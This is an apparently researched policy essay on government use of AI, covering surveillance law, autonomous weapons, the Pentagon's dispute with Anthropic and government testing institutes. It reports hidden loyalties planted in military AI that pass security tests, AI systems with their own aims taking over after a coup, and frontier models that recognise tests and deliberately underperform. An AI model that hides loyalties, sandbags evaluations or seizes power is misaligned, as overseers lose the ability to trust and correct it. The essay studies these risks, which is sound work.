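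National security systems used to have their own detailed rules. The Biden administration's National Security Memorandum 25, of October 2024, came with a framework that banned some uses of AI, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. President Trump rescinded the memorandum in June 2026 through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) and gave officials 90 days to write a replacement policy and a classified annex. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) justified the change by saying that the old memorandum had burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and made the armed forces dangerously dependent on single suppliers.

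The new memorandum bans "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" and requires agencies to respect the Constitution and privacy law. EPIC, a civil liberties group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the memorandum gives agencies little guidance on how to do so. Nobody can sue to enforce the memorandum, and a ban on unlawful surveillance covers only what other laws already prohibit.

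### Why laws on developers don't reach their government customers

Laws on frontier AI mostly regulate the company that trains the model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 makes large developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents. A police force that buys access to a developer's model has no duties under the act. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so secretly tracking thousands of protesters would not count. The definition also excludes lawful activities of the federal government. The EU's rules for general-purpose models likewise place their duties on the developer.

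There are good reasons for these laws to focus on developers. A regulator can supervise a few developers more easily than thousands of customers, and the developer is best placed to test a model before release. An American state also has little constitutional power to regulate federal agencies. But a government can use a model to do serious harm even when the model's developer obeys all of these laws.

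The remaining limits come from the contract and from any law that governs the activity. If the contract has an any-lawful-use term, which lets the government use a model for anything the law does not forbid, only the law limits that use. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* points out that nobody has settled whether the developer, the executive, the courts or Congress decides what is lawful. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the answer matters most for surveillance inside the United States and for autonomous weapons.

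### Buying data about residents

American police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location history from a phone company. The Supreme Court established this in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), where investigators had compelled the companies to hand over the data. Some federal agencies have concluded that they may buy similar data without a warrant, because the seller is willing and other customers can buy it too. The Defense Intelligence Agency explained this position to Senator Ron Wyden's office in 2021.

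Federal statutes leave the same gap. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 bars phone and internet companies from giving customer records to the government without legal process, but it doesn't generally apply to data brokers. A broker can collect people's locations from apps and sell an agency much the same information that a phone company would have to withhold. The Pentagon's intelligence rules even count information as "publicly available" if members of the public could buy it.

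A panel advising the Director of National Intelligence warned in 2022 that commercial data now covered nearly everyone, at a level of detail that had once required targeted surveillance. Intelligence agencies adopted a common policy in 2024 with extra safeguards for buying sensitive data, but the policy is internal, so an administration can change it without asking Congress.

Intelligence law is strictest about how agencies collect information. They normally need a court order to wiretap someone in the United States for intelligence purposes, and they must follow procedures approved by the attorney general when they handle Americans' data. Much less law governs how they may analyse records they already hold. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally forbids federal agencies to keep records of how people exercise their rights to free speech and assembly, except for authorised law enforcement. The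 Act protects only citizens and permanent residents.

An agency might be able to buy location histories, combine them with its own files and use a model to profile everyone in a city without breaking any specific rule. A court could find that the combination amounts to a search, because *Carpenter* rested on how much a long location history reveals about a person's life. But the agency's lawyers interpret the law first, and people who never learn about a purchase cannot challenge it.

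### What it costs to summarise a million people

Justice Samuel Alito observed in a 2012 case on GPS tracking that, before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were practical. Police could not afford to follow everybody. They could not afford to read everybody's records either, but language models have removed much of that expense.

Suppose an agency has a file on each of one million people and wants a short summary of every file. Developers charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. If each file has 5,000 tokens and each summary has 500, the job uses 5 billion tokens of input and 500 million of output. At $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the agency pays $10,000 for the model to read the files and $5,000 for it to write the summaries, a total of $15,000, or 1.5 cents per person.

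Those prices are in line with what developers charged for leading models in late 2025, as the launch prices of three models show.

| Model and launch date | Input price per million tokens | Output price per million tokens | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | $1.25 | $10 | $11,250 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | $2 | $12 | $16,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | $5 | $25 | $37,500 |

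Prices change with almost every release, so a current estimate needs current prices. The conclusion depends little on them, though, because even a tenfold increase on the original example would bring the cost to only $150,000. If clerks spent 15 minutes on each file, the same work would take 250,000 hours, or 125 people working full time for a year, and would cost $10 million at $40 an hour.

The calculation leaves out some costs. Buying the data and matching it to the right people could cost far more than the summaries, and providers of many models also charge for the text generated during reasoning. The model would make mistakes. If it got something important wrong in 1% of cases, 10,000 people would have a misleading file, and checking for errors would use up some of the labour the agency had saved. These costs and errors don't restore the old protection, because an agency that wants a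 list of suspects may not check for mistakes.

### Autonomous weapons

The Pentagon has a specific policy on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, whose current version dates from January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It does not ban such weapons, but their design must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and they must pass rigorous testing. Many also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive that review in cases of urgent military need.

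The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible and that human judgement does not require manual control. A commander might exercise that judgement by choosing where and when to release a weapon that then finds its own targets. America's allies use similarly open wording. According to The Cove, an Australian Army publication, Britain requires "appropriate human oversight" and NATO "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

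The directive also leaves out cyber operations, unarmed vehicles and anything that is not a weapon system. This matters for developers of language models, whose products are more likely to recommend targets than to fire at them. A model that draws up a list of people to attack may not count as a weapon system if an officer approves each name, even after only a few seconds. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, so the strength of a promise not to build them depends on the definition that comes with it.

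The policy is also about to change. In the June memorandum, Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, by early September. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a hasty revision, and asked how the department would reduce them if it shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement. Officials were still working on the update in late September, according to Washington Post reporting summarised in Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*. The Pentagon can rewrite the human-judgement requirement without a vote in Congress. That would change if Congress adopted a Senate committee's proposal to put the requirement into statute, described in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

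The law of war applies regardless of the directive. Armed forces must distinguish fighters from civilians, refrain from attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm relative to the military advantage, and take feasible precautions. People cannot pass these duties to a machine, but no treaty requires a person to approve every target. A commander can lawfully use an autonomous weapon if there is good reason to expect that it will hit only legitimate targets in the setting where it is used. That is much easier to show for a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles than for a drone searching a crowded city for enemy fighters.

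A draft text at UN talks in Geneva in September 2026 would have required a person to verify targets identified by AI before an attack. American and Russian negotiators pushed for changes for about 15 hours on the last day, and that provision was among those removed, Adevărul reported. For now, a developer that wants a human to check each target cannot count on the law to require it.

### Do the reasons for exemptions justify their breadth?

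Governments have good reasons to treat national security differently. A public register of intelligence software could help a hostile state avoid detection. An army under attack can't wait weeks for an impact assessment. The EU treaties also make each member state responsible for its own national security. Recital 24 gives this as one ground for the exemption, along with the role of international law in military matters.

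The need for secrecy justifies keeping information from the public, but not exempting an intelligence agency from testing its systems or from showing the results to an inspector or judge with a security clearance. Sharing the results carries some risk of leaks, but governments already accept that risk when they apply to a court for secret wiretap orders.

The need for speed is a reason to act first and seek approval afterwards, as European police may do for 24 hours in an emergency. It matters little for work that an agency plans months ahead, such as buying location data or building a database of residents. It also doesn't explain an exemption for software that the agency expects to use for years.

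National competence is a good legal argument about who should make the rules. It explains why the EU left the subject to its member states, but those states can still pass their own laws. The argument doesn't apply to US federal agencies, because Congress and the president have the authority to set binding rules for them.

The Pentagon's weapons directive suggests that narrower exemptions are workable. It requires testing, legal review and senior approval in one of the most sensitive areas of military work, and includes a waiver for emergencies. A legislature could take the same approach to surveillance by exempting agencies from publication but requiring them to test, keep records and submit to independent inspection. Some operations would still need a complete exemption, but the legislature could ask the agency to justify each one to someone outside its chain of command.

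## Deciding whether a government should have the final say

When the law permits a use of AI, or doesn't mention it, somebody still has to decide whether it goes ahead. A developer can leave that decision to a government, which means accepting the government as its principal, or keep part of the decision for itself by imposing usage restrictions.

The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over this choice. In mid-2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to adapt their models for military use. It wanted a contract term allowing any lawful use. Anthropic refused to let the armed forces use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

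### The case for an elected government

In February 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, made the democratic argument for giving the government the final say. "Congress writes bills, the president signs them, agencies write regulations, and people comply," he said, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026). In his view, a company that adds its own rules to those of Congress is making policy without a mandate. Voters can remove a president who misuses AI, but they can't remove Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

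Michael said that the Pentagon wanted guardrails, as long as they suited military work, and he pointed to existing surveillance law and the department's own rules on autonomy. He gave the example of a swarm of drones approaching a base faster than people can react. A supplier's blanket ban on autonomous weapons might prevent the soldiers there from defending themselves, while the supplier's staff would not share the danger.

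Governments are also legally responsible for defence. A state answers under international law for what its armed forces do, and courts can try commanders for war crimes. It makes sense for the people who will answer for an operation to decide how to conduct it. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei he would not let any company dictate the terms of operational decisions or object to individual uses. In a post reproduced in *Defense secretary Pete Hegseth designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*, he accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The maker of a fighter jet does not choose its targets, and the military regards AI as similar to any other technology or weapon it buys, according to Semafor's *Defense Secretary Pete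 Hegseth jabs Anthropic over safety policies*.

The worry about individual uses seems better founded than the worry about general restrictions. A commander can plan around a restriction written into a contract, but not around a supplier that might object halfway through an operation. Fortune (2026) reported that Michael went further, suggesting that a rogue developer could "poison the model" to make it useless to the military. According to S&P Global, however, the government conceded at a court hearing in March that it had no evidence Anthropic could update the model on Pentagon systems without the department's consent, and said an audit was under way.

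Governments can also make rules for every developer, while a company's restriction covers only its own products. If Anthropic refuses to help an agency with surveillance, the agency can ask a competitor, but a law against such help would bind both companies. People who want to slow AI down rely on this power. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and global cooperation. A company can admit evaluators on its own, but only states can conclude a treaty or force an unwilling developer to take part. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* also relies on states. Anyone who wants governments to restrain a whole industry has to accept that governments will sometimes overrule companies.

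The democratic argument is strongest when a legislature has decided the question, which Congress had not done in this dispute. The rule on human judgement in autonomous weapons was a Pentagon directive, and the surveillance statutes did not stop agencies from buying data about Americans. According to Pirate Wires, Amodei told CBS News that the law had not "caught up" with some of the dangers. Elected politicians also disagreed, and the members of Congress who oppose the president on this have a mandate from voters, as he does. Senator Edward Markey wrote to Hegseth on 27 February that decisions to use deadly force must remain in human hands (*Letter to DOD on AI vendor intimidation*, 2026).

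Amodei's two restrictions also rest on different kinds of reason. According to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026), he argued that frontier models are "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and that AI can now combine location records, browsing histories and social contacts into a profile of any American. The first is a technical judgement, and a model's maker may well know more than an elected government about how often it makes mistakes. The second is a judgement about how much surveillance a free country should tolerate, and a software company has no particular authority on that question.

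### A government that depends on its supplier

Critics of giving governments the final say begin with the conflict between buying AI and regulating it. Suppose an intelligence agency relies on a frontier model. A strict safety rule might delay the next version, and a ban would take the model away from government staff, so others in government have a reason to ask the regulator for leniency. The developer also has reason to avoid a quarrel, because it needs the government's help with chips, electricity, permits and contracts (*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, The Cairo Review, 2026). The people the model might harm take no part in these dealings.

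A government that fears driving companies away can become lenient even before it buys anything from them. In *Big Tech shouldn't be writing the rules for AI*, Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official who oversaw its recommendation on AI ethics, gives the example of the 2025 Paris AI summit, where the press paid more attention to the investment France had secured than to projects in the public interest.

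One reply is that buying gives a government power over suppliers. Public procurement is roughly 13% of GDP in the rich countries of the OECD, according to Ramos. A ministry doesn't have to wait for a new law to require safety tests in its contracts and exclude companies that fail them.

The American government's conduct in 2026 also looks aggressive. The Cairo Review reports that the government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 because it believed someone had found a way around the model's safeguards. Around the same time, the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos, the company's most capable model, to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. The Pentagon had also labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that a federal judge later ruled unlawful.

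These cases suggest a narrower version of the critique, that a dependent government may be strict about hackers but lenient about surveillance by its own agencies. The Fable 5 restriction concerned misuse by outsiders, and the Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing to allow uses it wanted. Neither case shows a government restraining its own use of a model.

### When AI replaces people who could refuse

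Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. In August 1991 members of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev soon collapsed. Salon (2026) quoted a warning that the constitutional protections in America's military structures depend on people who would, one hopes, disobey illegal orders.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this protection, even in established democracies. It describes three ways a small group could seize power using future systems that are more capable than people across a broad range of work.

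A head of government or military commander could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to him. He would no longer have to persuade thousands of soldiers and officials to join a coup, and they could not stop it by refusing to take part. The leaders of an AI project could also build a secret loyalty into military robots, which would pass their security tests and later turn on the government that bought them. Or a few senior people could keep exclusive access to the best AI systems for hacking, planning, persuasion and weapons design, and use them to gain power gradually until nobody could resist.

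The need for people who could refuse orders is a check on a government, and AI can weaken that check long before it can replace an army. Mass surveillance used to require thousands of analysts, any of whom might object or talk to a journalist. An agency that automates most of the analysis needs only a few dozen willing people. Current models are nowhere near able to replace an army, and nobody knows when later ones might be.

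Another objection is that human refusal was never a dependable protection. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing, but other units went in and fired on protesters. A model trained to refuse unlawful orders might do so more consistently than frightened conscripts. That would help only as long as the people who control its training wanted it to refuse. They could alter every copy with a single change, whereas an army contains many people who make up their own minds.

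The danger of secret loyalties is also a reason not to make companies the principal. A developer's chief executive could be the one attempting the coup, and an elected government with its own experts would be one of the main defences. Davidson and his co-authors therefore want to restrain both companies and governments. They recommend that AI projects enforce rules against misuse, check their models for hidden loyalties and share the most capable systems among several parties. They also recommend that governments set principles for their own use of advanced AI, supervise developers and buy critical systems from several independent suppliers.

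In a discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* on the forum LessWrong, one reader pointed out that a leader who replaces people with AI has to trust the AI, because he can't easily use people to control it while he seizes power. That might deter a cautious leader, but the reader concluded that an attempted coup would make it easier for AI systems with aims of their own to take over.

### When a state needs its citizens less

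A government could also stop serving its people without anyone plotting it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve their citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes, work and join the army. Even a dictatorship needs people to run its security service. States had a reason to build schools when they wanted skilled workers, and to extend political rights when they wanted motivated soldiers.

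If AI systems did most of the work, they would also generate most of the tax revenue, directly or through the companies that own them. The state would then lose less by neglecting its citizens' education and health. AI could replace police and intelligence officers, who can now refuse orders, and help break up protests before they grew. It might also draft and interpret laws too complex for most people to understand. Elections would continue, but governments would have fewer reasons to respect the results.

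Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which are funded by oil or similar income. These governments need less tax from their people and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Redistributing the profits of AI might not solve the problem, because citizens who now support the state through their taxes would come to depend on its payments, which would give the state power over them.

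They also accept that an AI-run state might be pleasant to live in, with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. These gains are one reason nobody might stop the change. Each ministry could have a good case for automating its own work, and a country that held back might fall behind its rivals.

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that people would notice and fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he argues that the scenario treats technology as the main driver of history. The scenario includes feedback that makes matters worse but leaves out feedback that would slow the change, such as organised opposition and political conflict. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to walk through it.

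Some existing states also fit the theory badly. Norway was a democracy before it found oil in 1969, and it remained one. Most rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners, who no longer work or serve in the army but do vote. These examples suggest that good institutions can outlast a state's need for its citizens' labour, at least when the institutions came first. The evidence is imperfect because Norway still taxes a large working population, and pensioners have children and neighbours whom the state needs.

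Jedlička's objection is more convincing for the near future than for the end of the automation process. Workers can strike while employers still need them, and police officers can refuse orders while they still have jobs. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that automation weakens protest, opposition has to succeed early. No state has yet automated enough of its work to test either prediction. Developers have reason to consider their government contracts together. A tax office, a police force and an army may each have a good reason to replace staff, and developers would not see the combined effect by reviewing each contract alone.

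### A worked illustration

A small model shows how the critiques fit together. Suppose that an official has to decide whether an agency may use an AI system. The use brings the agency a benefit, B, and does the public harm, H. The official permits it when

B > a × H

Here *a* measures how accountable the official is to the people harmed. At 0 the official can ignore them, and at 1 their harm counts as much as the agency's benefit.

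Suppose B is 30 and H is 100, in invented units. If a is 0.1, the official counts the harm as 10 and permits the use. If a is 0.5, the official counts the harm as 50 and refuses. The decision changes when a reaches 0.3, which is B divided by H. If the agency came to depend on the system and B rose to 60, the official would permit the use unless a was at least 0.6.

A government that relies on a supplier's model has a higher B. Its a falls when it replaces staff who might refuse, or when it needs its citizens less. Any of these changes can lead it to permit something it would otherwise have refused, even if the harm stays the same.

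The model leaves out benefits to the public, which are the reason for many government uses of AI. In the table, each use brings the agency a benefit of 30 and causes harm of 100, but searching for missing people also brings the public a benefit of 90.

| Use | Net effect on society | Official with a = 0.2 | Official with a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking protesters | 30 − 100 = −70 | Permits | Refuses |
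| Searching for missing people | 30 + 90 − 100 = +20 | Permits | Refuses |

The official with a = 0.5 rightly stops the tracking but also blocks the search, which would do more good than harm. An official who also gave the public benefit a weight of 0.5 would compare 30 + 45 with 50 and allow the search. Officials may therefore be too cautious if they hear only from the victims of AI, just as they may be too permissive if they hear only from their own agency.

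Other omissions matter too. The official may not know H, especially when the use is secret, and one who believed that the harm was 20 would permit the use even with a = 1. The people who benefit may not be the people who suffer. Some rights should not give way however large the benefit, which is why courts can forbid a use outright.

The same arithmetic applies to a company. If an executive has a = 0.2, a harm of 100 counts as 20, so the executive refuses a contract worth 10 to the company and accepts one worth 50. A company may refuse a use that an official would allow simply because the company has less to gain.

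### Leaving the decision to companies

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, supported Anthropic in court and welcomed its victory, but it doesn't want companies to decide how much privacy Americans have. In *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026), EFF criticizes Congress for leaving people dependent on "the whims of private companies" and objects that a few powerful people from the military and an AI company settle these questions in closed-door contract negotiations. It wants Congress to pass privacy safeguards.

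Google's history supports the objection, because voters had no say when it withdrew from a military project or when it returned to military work. After its staff revolted in 2018, the company withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme. By December 2025 a version of its Gemini model was available on the Pentagon's new AI portal, according to Semafor. Michael cited this return as an example for Anthropic to follow.

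Anthropic's restrictions were also negotiable. Breaking Defense noted that the company's general usage policy prohibited tracking anyone's location without consent, regardless of nationality. But Anthropic told the Pentagon it was willing to adapt its policies, and the surveillance limit it insisted on protected only Americans. Foreigners had no comparable promise and could not vote in American elections.

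Still, refusing to supply a product is different from governing. Anthropic could decline to help the Pentagon conduct surveillance, but could not forbid it. MeriTalk reported that the ruling in Anthropic's favour left the department free to choose another supplier by lawful means. An ordinary company may turn down work it considers wrong, and a government that can force it to accept has a power over private life that democracies normally reserve for emergencies.

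How much a company's refusal constrains a government depends on whether other suppliers can do the work. According to Axios, Claude was the only AI model in use for the military's most sensitive work when the dispute began, so Anthropic's position mattered far more than one supplier's normally would. If every leading developer adopted the same restriction, the effect could amount to a ban that no legislature had passed, and Michael's objection would be much stronger.

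A sensible division, then, is for the government to decide what it will do, within the law, and for the developer to decide what it will help with. The developer should state its limits before it signs a contract, so that commanders do not discover them during an operation, and should give the customer time to replace the model if the contract ends. Amodei offered the Pentagon this kind of transition, according to Common Dreams. This division would still leave the public without the legal protection that the EFF wants, since the next supplier may agree to everything the government asks.

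### Whom Americans trust to set limits

Several pollsters asked Americans about the dispute while it was in the news. Morning Consult interviewed adults online for ITIF, a technology think tank, which published the results in *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). YouGov's *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit how US* (2026) reports a poll for The Economist, and Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) covers registered voters. The table paraphrases the pollsters' summaries of the answers.

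| Poll | Sample | Answer favouring companies | Answer favouring the military |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF | 1,976 adults, 25 February | Companies may restrict uses, including domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons: 53% | Companies must give the military full access to ensure national security: 29% |
| YouGov | US adults, 6–9 March | Companies may restrict how the military uses their tools: 44% | The military may use the tools any way it wants: 25% |
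| Change Research | 1,541 registered voters, 8–12 March | The company decides, regardless of what the military wants: 42% | The military may use any important US-made technology, whether or not the company agrees: 17% |

Companies came out ahead each time, by 19 to 25 percentage points. But the pollsters did not offer the Pentagon's actual position, which was access for every lawful purpose. "Any way it wants" sounds more extreme, and the mention of domestic surveillance probably helped the companies. When Change Research also offered a compromise between the company and the military, 23% chose it. In ITIF's sample, 56% had heard little or nothing about the dispute they were judging.

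People can prefer a company's limits to military access without trusting companies. ITIF also reported that an independent scientific or ethics board was the most trusted on AI decisions, but only 22% of respondents chose it. Another 14% chose the military, 14% chose AI companies, and 25% were not sure.

Trust in the government depends heavily on who runs it. The Pew Research Center (2026) asked US adults in February how much confidence they had in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 67% had little or none, up from 62% in 2024. The presidency had passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys. That share rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and people who lean towards them, and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and their leaners. The government's dispute with Anthropic also divided people by party. Change Research found that 78% of Democrats sided with the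 company and 4% with Hegseth, while 14% of Republicans sided with the company and 62% with Hegseth. If a developer treats the government as its principal because the public trusts it, a different part of the public may be the one that trusts it after the next election.

Pew's respondents trusted companies only slightly more. The Next Web (2026) reported that 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

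The Tech Oversight Project's *National Tracking Poll #2512120* (2026) asked roughly 1,800 people in December 2025 how much they trusted President Trump's administration to regulate AI "in a way that protects the public". Of these, 36% answered "a great deal" or "a fair amount", and 55% answered "not a lot" or "not at all". Asked who benefits most when the president makes AI policy, 49% chose Big Tech and 7% chose ordinary consumers and families. The Tech Oversight Project campaigns against the power of large technology companies, so its choice of questions calls for some caution.

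Most people polled want the government to do more about AI, despite low confidence in it. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults in March, found that 74% thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), a survey of 1,330 people in February and March, 65% said the government had done "too little", and 52% wanted the federal government rather than the states to take the lead.

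People are warier of the government as a user of AI. *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, by Katie Harbath, describes a poll in which 81% of voters considered it essential or important for presidential candidates to have a clear plan for regulating AI and protecting jobs. But for every government use of AI the poll tested, more voters disapproved than approved. Wording matters here too. Quinnipiac found people almost evenly split, 45% to 44%, on whether the military should use AI in surveillance "for security purposes". When ITIF's pollsters asked about "mass surveillance", 54% called it too dangerous and 30% called it necessary for safety.

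All these polls cover the United States, and they can't settle who ought to decide. A majority may be wrong about how reliable a weapon is, and it may care little about surveillance of a minority. The polls do give some support to the EFF's position, because many of the voters who chose "something else" in the Change Research poll wanted Congress to make the rules.

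## Keeping government safety testing apart from government buying

A government that claims the final say over AI needs people who can find out what a model does. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) do this work, and both rely on developers to give them access. A developer has less reason to be open if the findings go to an office that is negotiating to buy the model, or to one that is angry because the developer won't sell. Buyers can also distort the results, since an army may play down faults in a model it depends on, or exaggerate them if it is in a dispute with the supplier.

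### How a testing agreement works

In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first American testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. The institute said it would get access to major new models before and after release, do joint research with the companies and suggest safety improvements. It published only an outline of the terms, so outsiders could not see what the parties had agreed about secrecy or passing results to other agencies.

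Testers with the narrowest access to a model can only send it requests and read the replies, as any customer does. A developer can also raise the tester's usage limits, let the tester retrain the model, or hand over the weights, the numbers that make up the model. Some developers supply a version without safeguards so the tester can see what a criminal could get from the model if the safeguards failed.

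Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a measure of testing that takes access into account. In simplified form, each tester contributes

weighted hours = hours × independence × access

Testing hours are multiplied by the tester's independence and access, each of which is at most 1. Mehta suggests an access weight of 1.0 for the model's full internals, 0.7 for permission to retrain it, 0.4 for raised usage limits and 0.2 for ordinary access, and calls these numbers placeholders. Suppose a fully independent institute tests a model for 500 hours with raised limits. That counts as 500 × 1 × 0.4 = 200 hours. The developer's own team, with an independence of 0.5, works for 1,000 hours with full access, which counts as 1,000 × 0.5 × 1 = 500 hours. Full access would raise the institute's total to 500. If its independence fell to 0.5 instead, perhaps because it had come to depend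 on an agency that wanted to buy the model, its total would fall from 200 to 100.

The institutes mostly test whether a model could help someone attack computer networks or make biological or chemical weapons. They ask it expert questions, set it tasks in simulated networks and try to get around its safeguards. Studies cited by Mehta have shown that some frontier models can recognise a test and deliberately underperform, so a reassuring result may understate what a model can do.

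The developer normally sees the results early, so it can fix the problems the testers found. Other parts of the government may see them too. The public usually gets a summary, which may come after the model is on sale, but sometimes gets nothing.

Neither institute can block a release. UK AISI has said since its founding that it is not a regulator and does not certify models as safe. Mehta points out that CAISI has no mandate to make companies report incidents or to enforce anything.

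OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls on Congress to make CAISI permanent and to require it, once it has the staff, to evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI would recommend changes, and the developer would decide whether to release the model and publish the findings with its response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could go ahead without penalty.

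It is reasonable to withhold a veto, because an institute that can stop a product worth billions will attract lobbying and lawsuits, and may lose the cooperation it needs to learn anything. But OpenAI's deadline rule would reward a government for underfunding its own testers, since every evaluation that an understaffed institute failed to finish would count as permission. OpenAI would also benefit from the rule as a developer, though its proposal asks for more money for CAISI.

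### Britain's institute and its change of name

The British government created a taskforce on frontier AI in 2023, with £100 million of initial funding, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, when it hosted the first international AI safety summit. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) explains that the government wanted to monitor the risks but refrained from regulating how companies develop frontier models. The government elected in 2024 promised to regulate this, but had not done so when the paper was written. The institute is still a unit of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology with no statute of its own, so a minister can change its remit without asking Parliament.

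In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the UK technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would focus on serious security risks, including weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a criminal misuse team, which it runs jointly with the Home Office. Kyle presented the change as a sharper focus on protecting the public and said the institute's work would stay the same. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, objected to dropping bias as a focus.

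That objection is especially strong when the state is the user, as Alvi Choudhury's wrongful arrest suggests. UK AISI gained a partnership with the Home Office to study crimes that other people commit with AI, but it dropped bias, the subject most relevant to the facial recognition that the Home Office funds. Other bodies, such as the Information Commissioner's Office, can still investigate bias, but they have less experience of testing frontier models.

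The announcement also mixed testing with buying. In the same press release, the government publicised an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its models in public services. Kyle's department is responsible for both UK AISI and the Government Digital Service, which promotes and builds digital services across government. One minister therefore wants both a candid assessment of Anthropic's models and a successful partnership with the company, though none of this shows that anyone has softened a test result.

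### America's institute, renamed twice

The Biden administration founded the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST belongs to the Commerce Department and publishes technical standards, which are mostly voluntary.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The new centre would concentrate on what the department called demonstrable risks, chiefly cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick also gave it two more tasks: assessing foreign AI systems and defending American companies against burdensome regulation abroad. The second fits poorly with testing, because an institute that has to argue for American products overseas has a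 reason not to publish bad news about them.

A year later the administration wanted more testing, and on 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that set up a voluntary review of powerful models before their release. A draft had given the government 90 days to examine each model, but the signed version allowed 30, after objections from industry and from Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks, according to PPC Land. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order.

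Officials completed the framework for these reviews on 3 August but kept the document, the measures they would use and the starting date secret, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). The framework was still secret five weeks later, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Officials have good reason to hide test questions, because developers could train their models on them. That reason doesn't apply to who runs the tests, what counts as a serious finding or which agencies receive the results.

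Meanwhile, the administration hired a CAISI director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In the autumn CAISI was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because Trump had ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

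In November two former officials said the White House had asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The centre had also stopped publishing reports on how safely particular models performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's.

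Critics told the Associated Press (AP) that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen. A tester is not much use if nobody in power listens to it, but its reports also lose value once readers suspect that a political office has edited them. The allegation rests on anonymous sources, and the White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

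### What the tests have produced

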